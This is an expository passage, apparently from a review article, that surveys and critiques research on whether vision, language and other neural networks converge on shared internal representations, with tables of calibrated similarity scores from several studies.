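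When researchers report the best of many layer pairs, the threshold has to account for that selection. In each round, Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffle to every layer of the second model, score every pair of layers and keep the highest score. They set the threshold from these highest scores. Separate shuffles would remove the resemblance between neighbouring layers and overstate how high the best score can get by chance. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the highest result is not enough, because in simulations with unrelated models that result still rose with depth.

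The procedure works with any similarity measure, including those that have no debiasing formula. In tests on random data, it wrongly found similarity at most 5 per cent of the time, as intended. It detected a planted common signal more often as the signal became stronger.

It does assume that the inputs are interchangeable, but successive moments in a recording are not, because each resembles the one before. *The Platonic Brain* (2026), a study of models trained on electrical recordings from the scalp, therefore shifts one sequence relative to the other and moves whatever runs off the end back to the start. This breaks the match in time between the two sequences but preserves almost all of the order within each.

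### The re-analysis of vision and language models

Gröger and colleagues applied the procedure to the experiment behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They compared 17 vision models with 12 language models on 1,024 pictures and captions from Wikipedia, using the highest-scoring pair of layers for each of the 204 model pairs. For each similarity measure, they calculated the correlation between the language models' capability and their similarity to the vision models.

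| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a function that falls off with distance | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Procrustes (48 pairs only) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Correction removes about half of the correlation for measures that depend on all distances, but almost none for nearest-neighbour scores. A correlation of 0.45 is still positive, but it measures how consistently a score rises, not how much. Gröger and colleagues found no systematic increase in calibrated CKA with model size.

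They also tested whether models agree on how close an input's neighbours are, using a version of CKA that responds only to very short distances. They found no similarity beyond chance for most pairs of models. Vision and language models thus agree to some extent on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the exact distances between them.

From these results, Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks with different objectives, data and modalities are converging on shared local neighbourhood relationships. They present it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis. The name contrasts Aristotle's interest in relations between things with Plato's ideal forms. "Local" is relative here, because ten neighbours out of 1,023 can still be a coarse grouping.

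Calibration casts doubt on whether global similarity grows, but it does not show that the similarity is absent, since all 204 pairs beat chance on both kinds of measure. However, two models can beat chance with very little similarity. For one pair of layers, chance nearest-neighbour scores vary by only about 0.001 around 0.01, if the inputs are treated as independent. A score of 0.02 would therefore be highly significant, even though the two models would share, on average, only about 2 per cent of each input's neighbours. A significant result means that two models have something in common, which is much weaker than having the same representation.

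Similarity has no true scale to check a score against, so Gröger and colleagues report whether there is evidence of convergence without claiming to prove or disprove it. They allow that global convergence might appear in larger or different experiments. Calibration does not correct for poorly chosen test inputs or a biased choice of models.

### Whether calibration removes too much

Shi and colleagues argue that calibration may have removed a real trend in CKA. The chance level of CKA differs between layers because some have more effective dimensions than others, and the threshold for a best-of-all-layers score is set mainly by the layers with the highest chance level. Suppose the best match, with a CKA of 0.30, occurs between layers with a chance level of 0.05, while another pair of layers has a chance level of 0.25. The threshold will then be about 0.25, and calibration will remove most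 of the 0.30 score even though little of it was due to chance. If the highest chance level grows faster with model size than the best match does, calibration can turn a rising trend into a falling one.

This happened in some language model families. The table gives the correlation between model size and the best CKA with vision models, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Raw | After calibration |
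|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Shi and colleagues predicted the drop in the LLaMA-1 family from the language and vision models' individual representations, before comparing the larger LLaMA-1 models with any vision model. A similar prediction for Pythia failed because its raw scores grew faster than the threshold. With the layer fixed in advance at the middle or end of each model, the calibrated CKA trend kept its direction in all four families. The nearest-neighbour score avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for every layer.

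The objection is good, but it does not establish global convergence. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. The result also depends on cutting off extreme values in the vectors before comparing models, as Huh and colleagues did. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer reversed from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA, and from 0.84 to −0.92 for nearest neighbours. The nearest-neighbour trend thus holds after calibration, but not after every change in method.

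The two groups also disagree about debiased CKA, which has an average chance level of zero at every layer and should need little further correction. Gröger and colleagues report that calibration lowered its correlation with capability from 0.65 to −0.01, whereas Shi and colleagues found changes of at most 0.06. Gröger and colleagues' figure is for all models together, while Shi and colleagues' is for trends within families, which may explain some of the difference.

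### Which relations match and which distances match

Unlike the nearest-neighbour score, CKA covers distant pairs of inputs and uses the sizes of similarities. Either difference could explain the contrast between their results. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of the two differences.

One global measure compares two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that joins all the inputs. The score is the share of links that appear in both trees, regardless of their lengths. The measure is global because each tree connects every input, whereas a nearest-neighbour graph may leave a cluster of dogs unconnected to a cluster of boats.

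They then make both scores stricter by giving each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well the two models agree on its length:

weight = exp(−|log a − log b| ÷ t),

where a and b are the distances in the two models, after rescaling each model's distances to a common scale, and t is the tolerance. If the two distances differ by 10 per cent, the weight is 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and less than 0.0001 at t = 0.01.

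With the same calibration, the same 204 pairs of models all scored above chance on both neighbours and tree links. The pairs ranked in almost the same order on both scores, with a correlation of 0.97, and both scores generally rose with model size. Both fell at nearly the same rate as the tolerance became stricter.

| | Neighbours | Tree links |
|---|---|---|
| Score kept at t = 0.1, compared with ignoring distances | 39% | 35% |
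| Score kept at t = 0.01 | 6% | 5% |
| Correlation with language-model size, ignoring distances | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| The same at t = 1 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| The same at t = 0.0001 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The scores fall partly because a stricter tolerance can only lower the weights. The fall in the correlations is more informative, because shrinking every score by the same factor would not change the correlations. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, at both local and global scales, and much less on how far apart the inputs are. They found a similar pattern when they replaced distance with cosine similarity (the inner product of two vectors after scaling both to length 1), and when they replaced still images with video.

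The global half of this conclusion is less secure. The link from each input to its nearest neighbour is always part of the tree, so two models with many nearest neighbours in common necessarily share many tree links. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links were of this kind. The other shared links, which join separate clusters, were more common than expected by chance in nearly all pairs of models, but the study found no clear evidence that they became more common with model size.

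Disagreement about distances may not matter much for whether learners share category boundaries. A learner can have a category for dogs if dogs lie closer to one another than to other things, whatever the exact distances. Shared links between clusters would reveal more about how categories fit together, but the evidence of convergence is weakest for these links.

### Untrained networks as a second baseline

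Shuffling shows what score two models would get if their inputs did not correspond, but not how much of the similarity comes from learning. Two photographs of snow have similar pixels, and even a network with random weights will often turn similar pixels into similar vectors. Two untrained networks can therefore both give the snow photographs similar vectors, and their score will fall when an experimenter shuffles the inputs, even though neither network has learned anything.

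To measure how much similarity arises without training, researchers give the same inputs to trained networks and to networks with the same designs but random weights, then compare their similarity scores. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) made this comparison for the 79 designs behind 162 trained vision models, scoring how consistently the dimensions of one model's representation reappear in others. The untrained networks averaged 0.22 when compared with one another, far above chance. The study suggests that network design and image statistics may contribute to these shared dimensions.

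Gröger and colleagues also tested unrelated random networks on shared inputs, and the calibrated CKA stayed at zero. However, the inputs were random numbers, which have no groups of similar items for two networks to preserve. The test confirms that calibration removes the effect of width, but untrained networks could still score above zero on real photographs by preserving similarities among the photographs themselves.

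An untrained baseline needs as much care as any other score. Several studies have reported that untrained networks match the brain's visual areas at least as well as trained ones. *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1* (2026), which uses RSA on brain scans of the first visual area of the cortex (V1), traces this result to a normalisation choice. If researchers leave the average response to each image in the data, overall response strength dominates the comparison, especially for the untrained network. The apparent contribution of training can therefore change with a processing step unrelated to learning.

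## Comparing models of the same kind as they grow

The simplest test of convergence gives two models the same input. Two vision models can process the same photograph, so any disagreement between them must come from the models and their training. A photograph and its caption never carry quite the same information, so a disagreement between a vision model and a language model could also come from their inputs.

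Researchers can vary a model's size, training data, architecture (the design of its layers) and objective (the task it is trained on). Strong models usually differ from weak ones in several of these ways, so ranking models by strength does not show which difference matters. A controlled comparison changes one factor and holds the others fixed.

Huh and colleagues expect models that do more tasks well to have more similar representations. They argue that each extra task rules out some representations, which leaves these models fewer ways to differ than weaker models have. Larger networks can also compute a wider range of functions, which makes them more likely to reach the best solution.

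### 78 vision models in 2024

Huh and colleagues tested this on 78 vision models and 19 image classification tasks. For each task, they trained a simple classifier on each model's representations and counted the task as solved if the model reached at least 80 per cent of the best model's performance. They then grouped the models by how many tasks they solved, and measured the average nearest-neighbour score within each group on 1,000 photographs of places. Models that solved more tasks had representations more similar to one another.

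Chance has little effect on nearest-neighbour scores, so it is unlikely to explain this result. The choice of models is a bigger problem. Of the 78 models, 49 used the same small network, ResNet-18, and the same training objective, but each was trained on a different image collection, some of which contained only artificial images. The strongest models were probably mostly among the 17 vision transformers, a newer and often larger design, which were trained on large collections of photographs. The weak models may therefore have differed from one another because of their training data rather than their weakness.

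### Recurring dimensions in 162 vision models

*Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, from May 2026, covers more models and separates these factors. It also identifies which properties of objects the models have in common. The method has five steps:

1. Give every model the same 22,248 photographs, 12 for each of 1,854 kinds of object, and record the vectors z at the second-to-last layer.
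2. Convert the distance between each pair of photographs into a similarity between 0 and 1, where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance: Sᵢⱼ = exp(−‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖² ÷ 2σ²).
3. Find 50 numbers for each photograph, none of them negative, that reproduce the similarities as closely as possible: Sᵢⱼ ≈ Wᵢ₁Wⱼ₁ + Wᵢ₂Wⱼ₂ + … + Wᵢ₅₀Wⱼ₅₀.
4. For each pair of models, match their 50 dimensions one to one so that total agreement is as high as possible. The agreement between two dimensions is the squared cosine similarity of their values across all the photographs.
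5. Apply null calibration to each agreement and average the results over the other 161 models. This average is the dimension's universality score.

One dimension might have high values for animals and another for food. Two photographs are similar if they have high values on the same dimensions. The values cannot be negative, which excludes most rotations, including the dog-and-leash rotation described earlier, which contains a value of −0.71. This study can therefore compare individual dimensions, which CKA cannot do. However, the dimensions come from the analysis, and a model's later layers may not use them as units.

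Universality scores ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeating the analysis on a single model from different random starting points gave a typical agreement of 0.84, so even the most widely shared dimensions fell well short of the practical maximum. Most models had both widely shared dimensions and dimensions that hardly recurred in other models.

To find out what the dimensions represented, the researchers showed people the 64 photographs with the highest values on each of 1,059 dimensions. People saw no clear pattern in 78 per cent of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4 per cent of the most universal. Of the most universal dimensions, 80 per cent grouped photographs by a kind of object or a concept, sometimes together with appearance. Differences between object categories also accounted for more of the variation in the shared dimensions, about 78 per cent in the most universal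 tenth compared with about 29 per cent in the least universal tenth.

These results are some of the best evidence that models share human-like concepts and not just similar geometry. Models with more universal dimensions also predicted people's similarity judgements better (a correlation of 0.76). However, the photographs show everyday objects that people had already sorted into categories, and people built most of the models for tasks they find useful. The less universal dimensions mattered just as much to which objects each model represented as similar, so the shared concepts are only part of a model's representation.

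The study then compared average universality scores between groups of models that differed mainly in one factor.

| What differed | Models compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 models of four broad designs, all trained to classify the same photographs | Not significant |
| Objective | 23 models of one design, trained on different visual tasks | Large: highest for recognising objects and scenes, lowest for two-dimensional tasks such as removing noise |
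| Objective, without human labels | 10 models of one design | Higher for methods that learn to tell images apart, but not significant |
| Amount of data | 6 models trained on a standard photograph collection and 6 on a larger version | None found |
| Source of web data | 7 models with the same design and objective | Less variation than among 7 random models |
| Variety of data | 4 models of one design | 0.056 for a model trained only on faces, up to 0.106 for varied objects |
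| Size | All 162 | Correlation of 0.08, not significant |
| Accuracy on a standard photograph test | The 101 with a reported accuracy | Rank correlation of −0.04, not significant |

The study concludes that none of these factors explains universality. Large samples support this conclusion well for size and accuracy. It is too strong for the objective, which had a clear effect among the 23 models. The comparison of methods without labels included only 10 models, a small sample for testing what looked like a large difference.

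The lack of a link with accuracy seems to contradict the 2024 result, which may be because the two studies cover different ranges of competence. The 2024 set included networks trained only on artificial images, while the 101 models with a reported accuracy on photographs were probably all fairly competent at recognising objects. Similarity could rise as models go from poor to adequate and then level off. The low scores of models trained on one narrow task or only on faces also fit the idea that varied training makes models alike. If so, broadly trained models would not become much more alike as their accuracy improved further.

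### Trained and untrained language models

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. Their main group contained 14 models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters. They added two models, with 70 billion and 72 billion parameters, to check whether the results held at larger sizes. For each problem, they took each model's vector at the last position of the text. They also tested versions of the 14 models with random parameters.

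The untrained models were more alike than the trained ones. The vision study found a smaller difference in the same direction.

| Average similarity within each group | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Language models, nearest neighbours (k = 5) | 0.592 | 0.435 |
| Vision models, universality of dimensions | 0.223 | 0.196 |

Usama and Chang did not calibrate their CKA scores, but chance is unlikely to explain the result. By the formula given earlier, chance could produce a CKA of 0.864 only if the untrained representations had almost 700 effective dimensions. The chance level for nearest neighbours is about 0.006. A more likely cause is the wording of the problems. Language models combine information from different words through a mechanism called attention. A model with random weights spreads its attention almost evenly over the words in a problem,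 so the final vector is close to an average over those words. Problems that share many words therefore get similar vectors, as the snow photographs did.

Models can therefore be highly similar without being competent. Usama and Chang also argue that training makes models less similar, and that their remaining similarity comes from shared architecture and data. The scores do not establish this, because trained models could resemble each other for different reasons than untrained models do. The vision study compared the two groups directly. Untrained models scored 0.047 against trained ones, barely above the 0.030 for random noise, so in vision, at least, training replaces one shared structure with another.

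The result may also depend on which layers are compared. Usama and Chang report a CKA of 0.944 in the middle layers of trained models, higher than the average for untrained models. Trained models may be less alike than untrained ones overall but more alike in the middle layers, which researchers usually care about.

None of this tests whether trained models become more alike as they improve, though the two largest models provide a little evidence. They solved about 80 per cent of the problems, compared with 25 to 71 per cent for the others, but including them raised average CKA by less than 0.01 on both hard and easy problems.

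### Similarity on problems that models fail

Usama and Chang also found that the models were more alike on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved, and 0.830 on problems that at least 10 solved. The nearest-neighbour score was also higher on the hard problems, at 0.645 compared with 0.584. If the similarity came from representing the world accurately, one would expect the models to be more alike on the easy problems.

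The effect depends heavily on the subject.

| Subject | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions | +0.084 |
| Everyday situations | +0.007 |
| Mathematics | −0.122 |

The average of these four differences is about 0.02, compared with 0.067 when all the problems are pooled, so much of the pooled difference may come from the mix of subjects in the hard and easy groups. Group size could also add a little, because CKA has a higher chance level with fewer inputs and there were 201 hard problems and 224 easy ones. But four models without the usual training to follow instructions showed a larger difference (0.962 against 0.827), even though their easy group was smaller than their hard group. The effect appears to be real in some subjects but does not hold generally.

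Usama and Chang suggest that models spread their attention more evenly over the text of a hard problem, which makes their representations less distinctive. In the six models they checked, the evenness of attention was moderately correlated with difficulty. They suggest that mathematics is different because it allows few correct methods, so models that succeed must work alike. They acknowledge arriving at this explanation after seeing the result.

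This finding compares problems rather than models, so it does not contradict the claim that stronger models are more alike. All models could be more alike on hard problems than on easy ones, while strong models were still more alike than weak ones on any given problem. The finding does show that agreement is a poor sign of understanding, since two models may represent a problem in the same way because neither represents more than its wording.

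Similarity also depended on the stage of processing. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. CKA was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. They conclude that models encode problems in similar ways but answer them in different ways. The size of the drop is uncertain, because it is hard to reconcile with their figure of 0.917 for deep layers.

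### World models during training

A world model predicts how its surroundings will change after an action, which lets a robot or game-playing agent plan ahead. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether learning the same dynamics makes such models alike. Each model had a vision network and a predictor. They varied only the vision network between models and kept it fixed during training, while the predictor learned. They then compared the predictors' internal representations in five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze, pushing an object and handling a rope.

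The reference was the predictor that planned best overall, which used the smallest version of the vision transformer DINOv2. In most tasks, two predictors with quite different vision transformers, SigLIP and MAE, became more similar to the reference during the first ten rounds of training. A predictor with a ResNet, an older convolutional design, stayed far from the reference throughout.

The fixed vision networks were already somewhat similar to one another, so the predictors might have inherited their similarity. To check, Li and colleagues measured similarity in the vision networks and in the predictors after one and ten rounds of training. It was usually lower in the predictors after one round than in the vision networks, but often rose by the tenth. The predictors did not generally become more like their own vision networks between the first and tenth rounds, so the later rise seems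 to come from learning the task.

But similarity did not closely follow competence. In the maze, the ResNet model reached its goal 76 per cent of the time, slightly more often than the three larger DINOv2 models (72 to 74 per cent), yet it was the least similar to the reference and they were the most similar. SigLIP succeeded every time but was less similar than those three DINOv2 models. The broad ranking held through up to 50 rounds of training, although similarity sometimes rose, fell or levelled off.

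In the world-model study, architecture mattered more than success. That result depends on a single ResNet, which was also the weakest planner in most of the other tasks. The vision study found no significant effect of architecture, but it compared only networks trained on the same classification task and examined only dimensions that people could in principle interpret.

### Features shared across language models

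To find out whether models share particular concepts, many researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each vector as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. One feature might be active only in text about dogs. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) calls a feature universal if it corresponds to the same concept regardless of the model's size or architecture. It reports that features remain similar across language models of different sizes.

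Training a separate dictionary for each model and then matching the features gives only partial agreement, which is hard to interpret because two dictionaries can differ even when they come from the same model and data. Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, instead trained one dictionary for four language models from different developers, each with about a billion parameters. Each model had its own mapping from vectors to the shared features and back. The shared dictionary captured 80.3 per cent of the variation in the models' vectors, compared with 83.1 per cent for separate dictionaries. On the same text, the strengths of the shared features were 1.8 times as strongly correlated across models as those of features trained separately and then matched.

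The method produces some of this agreement. During training, all four models had to use the same features for each piece of text, and one model's features had to reconstruct the vectors of the others. Ognev and colleagues therefore also tested each model without letting the others influence which features it used. Most features still served all four models about equally. The researchers claim only that one dictionary can serve these four models, not that the models would arrive at the same features independently.

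*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) also uses one dictionary for several language models, after translating their vectors into a common space. For each of 590 features, the researchers compared the inputs that activated it most strongly in different models. Typically, 57 per cent of the inputs on one model's list were also on the other's. The models share the core examples of many features but often differ in which other cases they include. Many such near matches would count against the natural abstraction hypothesis.

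### Networks with the same output and different insides

Two networks can behave identically and still have different internal representations, so competence does not determine representation. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example using small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network receives the position of a pixel and outputs its colour, so the finished picture shows its output for every possible input. Each internal unit can be drawn as a picture in the same way.

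One network that draws a skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from random variations. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layers but random starting weights, to draw a skull that looks identical.

The networks are very different inside. In the bred network, left–right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Changing one weight can open the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, the layers contain irregular patches, and the two sides become symmetrical only at the output. Changing almost any weight distorts the whole skull. Kumar and colleagues call this representation fractured, because it builds one regularity out of separate pieces, and entangled, because features that should vary independently affect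 each other.

The trained network might still contain the same units in a rotated form, like the dog-and-leash encoding. To test this, Kumar and colleagues redrew its layers along their principal components and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disordered in both tests, while the bred network still changed in meaningful ways. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder pictures.

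These networks are tiny, and each learned only one picture. The argument from competence allows for this, since it predicts convergence among models that must solve many tasks. People also chose which pictures to breed at every step, which may have favoured networks that vary in ways people find natural. There is much less evidence from large models. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but gave the wrong total for the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as if it had no single procedure for adding. They accept that such errors are harder to find in newer models, but note that the skull network makes no errors at all.

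## Comparing vision models with language models

A vision model and a text-only language model cannot process the same inputs, so researchers give the vision model images and the language model their captions. If the nearest neighbours of a dog photograph in the vision model are photographs 7, 12 and 40, they check whether the nearest neighbours of its caption in the language model are captions 7, 12 and 40.

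Agreement between a vision model and a language model is better evidence for convergence than agreement between two vision models, which may match because they respond to the same pixels. A vision model and a language model can match only on what appears in both the picture and its caption. But a low score is harder to interpret, because the caption may leave out much of what the picture shows. The caption "Rex at the beach", for example, does not mention the dog's breed, its pose or the weather.

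### The 2024 experiment

Huh and colleagues compared models using 1,024 pairs of images and captions from Wikipedia. They measured the similarity of two models by counting how many of each input's ten nearest neighbours the models shared, and a language model's skill by how well it predicted ordinary web text. More skilled language models were more similar to vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Stronger vision models were also more similar to language models. Similarity was higher for CLIP, a family of vision models trained to match images with captions, but fell after CLIP models were further trained to classify images.

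The scores reached only about 0.16 out of 1. At that level, two models share on average 1.6 of an input's ten neighbours, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a sign of major differences.

The result also depends on how the experimenter turns a caption into a single vector. Huh and colleagues averaged the vectors for all the caption's words. They found no strong similarity when they used only the vector at the last position, which is where a language model predicts the next word.

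Huh and colleagues suspected that short captions lowered the similarity scores. To test this, they had a language model summarise very detailed image descriptions at several lengths, and found that longer captions gave higher similarity. They therefore proposed that similarity has an upper limit, set by the information that the two inputs share and by the capacity of each model. Some information isn't fully shared, since a photograph can't show "I believe in the freedom of speech" and a sentence can't fully convey a total solar eclipse. They did not know whether this limit matters in practice.

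### Enlarging the gallery

The gallery is the set of inputs from which neighbours are chosen. With only 1,024 inputs, an image's nearest neighbour may have little in common with it, because the gallery contains nothing closer. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026, *Back into Plato's Cave*) tested whether the similarity between vision and language models remains when closer neighbours are available.

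One example is a photograph of a car. In a small gallery, both models may pick the only other car. In a large one, they may make different but sensible choices, with the vision model picking a car in the same pose and the language model picking a caption that names the same make.

Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 Wikipedia pairs as queries and enlarged the gallery, first to a million Wikipedia pairs and then to 15 million pairs from the wider web. They removed near-duplicate images and exact-duplicate captions. They mainly compared the vision model DINOv2 with the language model OpenLLaMA.

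| Gallery | Score at k = 1 | Score at k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 pairs | 0.058 | 0.135 |
| 15 million pairs | 0.001 | 0.008 |

With the largest gallery, the two models shared about one neighbour for every 12 queries, out of a possible ten per query. That is still far above chance, which is less than one in a million. But most of the remaining matches were near-duplicates that the filter had missed, such as the same picture cropped a few pixels differently.

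A larger gallery makes the test harder for any two models, so Koepke and colleagues repeated it with pairs of models from the same modality. At k = 1, two sizes of OpenLLaMA stayed between 0.59 and 0.62, and two sizes of DINOv2 between 0.35 and 0.45, while the vision–language pair fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Scores for same-modality pairs fell by at most a factor of two, compared with a factor of about 50 for the vision–language pair.

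Two sizes of one model are an easy comparison because they share a design and a training procedure. DINOv2 and CLIP do not, and this pair scored lower than the same-family pairs but was still much more stable than the vision–language pair.

Shi and colleagues found the same ordering on a different collection, using galleries of 256 to 16,384 images. At k = 10, the median score for vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the gallery grew. The rates of decline imply the following effect each time the gallery doubles:

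| Pair | Share of the score kept per doubling |
|---|---|
| Two language models that differ only in their random start | 99% |
| Two vision models | 86% |
| A vision model and a language model | 67% |
| Unrelated models (chance) | 50% |

The decline for vision models shows that fine-grained disagreement also occurs within a single modality, though vision–language pairs have much more of it.

### Why a larger gallery makes the test finer

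As the gallery grows, an input must be closer to count as one of the ten nearest, even though the representations stay the same. Suppose the second model places each photograph about one unit away from where the first model places it. If the ten nearest neighbours of a dog photograph are spread over 50 units, most of them will remain among its ten nearest in the second model. If a larger gallery packs the ten nearest into a tenth of a unit, the same displacement will push nearly all of them out of the top ten.

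Shi and colleagues state this as a theorem about a boundary around an input that just contains its k nearest neighbours in the first model. The expected number of neighbours that differ between the two models is close to the expected number that move across the boundary in the second model. As the gallery grows with k fixed, the boundary moves inward, so the score depends on smaller and smaller distances.

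They also conjecture that, in the limit, the score should approach 1 if the two models agree up to a local change of scale, and 0 if one model clearly separates inputs that the other places arbitrarily close together. A photograph of a dog facing left and one of the same dog facing right might have almost the same caption, so a vision–language pair could easily fall into the second case. The observed decline fits this case, but the conjecture has not been proved.

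If k instead increases in proportion to the gallery, the boundary of the neighbourhood stays where it is. Koepke and colleagues set k to n/100, the nearest 1 per cent of the gallery, which is about 10 neighbours out of 1,024 or 150,000 out of 15 million. The vision–language score then held steady as the gallery grew. The 2024 experiment therefore measured a real but coarse similarity that does not depend on the gallery being small.

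The relation between a language model's skill and its similarity to DINOv2 depends in the same way on k, the number of neighbors compared. In the gallery of a million items, better language models were no more similar to DINOv2 at k = 10, but they were again more similar at k = n/100.

Koepke and colleagues tested several other explanations for the decline. It persisted with larger models, with models from other families and when they chose the best pair of layers again for each gallery. When they replaced the captions of a million Wikipedia images with descriptions of about 500 words, written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the scores rose at every gallery size but still fell as the gallery grew.

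### Newer language models

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis predicts that similarity will keep rising as models improve. To check this, Koepke and colleagues returned to the original 1,024 pairs with k = 10. They fitted a straight line to 19 language models from the 2024 paper, using each model's benchmark score to predict its similarity to DINOv2. Then they applied the same line to 36 newer models and calculated

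R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² ÷ Σ(a − ā)²,

where a is a newer model's actual similarity score, â is the score the old line predicts and ā is the average score of the newer models. A value of 1 means perfect prediction. A negative value means that the line predicts worse than simply guessing the average for every model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | R², original models | R², newer models |
|---|---|---|---|
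| Wikitext | Predicting text | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| ARC | Science questions | 0.70 | −0.58 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.43 | −0.66 |
| LogiQA2 | Logical reasoning | 0.43 | −1.41 |
| GSM8K | Arithmetic problems | 0.34 | −1.75 |

The trend partly continues for the two benchmarks closest to what language models learn in their initial training. It does not hold for the other four, where newer models score higher on these benchmarks but are no more similar to DINOv2.

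Many newer models receive extra training to follow instructions or to reason, which could have moved their representations away from those of vision models. But the trend line also did not fit 25 newer models without such training on any of the six benchmarks. It did not fit on any of the six when similarity was measured with calibrated CKA or RSA either, although CKA had shown little trend even among the original models.

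Curves fitted to all 55 models with CKA and RSA, without assuming a straight line, flatten over the range of the newer models. This is better evidence that similarity has stopped rising than the negative R², because the old line would also predict poorly if similarity were still rising but more slowly.

The prediction fails here in its simple form, but there are reasons for caution. Training on reasoning problems can raise a model's arithmetic score without changing how it represents a caption about a dog, so reasoning benchmarks may be a poor measure of the competence that matters here. The vision models also did not improve along with the language models. The levelling off appeared with all four sizes of DINOv2, but perhaps none of these is good enough to match a better language model more closely. The check also leaves out the strongest current systems, since its newest language models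 date from 2025 and its largest has 70 billion parameters.

### Several captions for one image

The 2024 experiment gave each image one caption, although any image or caption has many possible matches. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of multiple matches with one dataset that has up to 12 generated images for each caption and another that has up to 11 generated captions for each image.

Neighbour scores collapsed as they added images or captions, while CKA and RSA hardly changed.

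| | k = 10, before and after | CKA, range | RSA, range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding images for each caption | 0.119 → 0.012 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Adding captions for each image | 0.110 → 0.008 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.37–0.40 |

If twelve images share the caption "a dog on a leash", the nearest neighbours of one of them are mostly the other eleven. The caption appears only once among the texts, so its nearest neighbours have to be captions of other things. The two lists of neighbours differ, so the neighbour score falls even if both models have done well. Koepke and colleagues found a similar decline with Wikipedia images that naturally have several captions. They accept that the decline reflects a limitation of the score, not a disagreement between the models.

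This effect may also explain part of the decline in large galleries. Before filtering, the Wikipedia collection contained more than 2,000 images captioned "coat of arms" and more than 2,000 captioned "Town hall". The filter removed exact repeats but not differently worded captions with nearly the same meaning, so many images in a gallery of millions have captions that barely distinguish them. The 500-word descriptions should have removed most of this ambiguity, but the scores fell anyway, so ambiguity is probably not the whole explanation.

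### Video and audio

Koepke and colleagues repeated the gallery test with 100,000 videos and 100,000 sound recordings, each with a text description. Scores again fell at fixed k and stayed stable at k = n/100. Stronger language models were slightly more similar to the video model but no more similar to the audio model. Very short captions may explain the audio result. Both tests used fewer models than the image test.

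In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić found a clearer trend for video. After calibration, neighbour scores rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two largest of the four video models. The two smaller ones seemed to limit the score, however capable the language model was. This supports the concern that DINOv2 could be limiting the scores of newer language models.

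### The same-modality ceiling

A score of 1 is an unrealistic standard, since even two good vision models do not reach it. Koepke and colleagues instead report the vision–language score as a share of a same-modality ceiling, which is the similarity between two good models that receive the same kind of input.

The comparison used ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes such as dog breeds and types of boat. Gemini described each photograph at lengths from one sentence to more than 1,000 words. Twelve language models encoded the descriptions, and DINOv2 encoded the photographs. All scores were calibrated.

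Koepke and colleagues use the classes to calculate RSA, the correlation between two models' distances, in three ways. Global RSA uses the distances between all the photographs. Within-class RSA uses only the distances between photographs of the same class, such as poodles, and averages the results over the classes. Between-class RSA first replaces each class with its average vector, which leaves only the arrangement of the classes. All three correlate the ranks of the distances, not their sizes.

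| Measure | Vision–language similarity as a share of the vision ceiling |
|---|---|
| CKA | 83–92% |
| Between-class RSA | about 84% (0.79 against 0.94 for the least similar vision pair) |
| Within-class RSA | 77–85% |
| Global RSA | 51–58% |

Vision–language similarity rose with description length but levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words, well below the ceiling. It also levelled off for the original Wikipedia images, where RSA rose from 0.48 with the shortest Gemini descriptions to 0.64 with the longest, and CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82. The original Wikipedia captions gave lower scores than any of the Gemini descriptions.

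Koepke and colleagues conclude that most of the remaining gap arises because both kinds of model have the fine detail but arrange it differently. They compare the two kinds of model to animals with different *Umwelten*, the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term for the world as a particular species perceives it. A tick's world, for example, consists largely of warmth, and a bat's of echoes.

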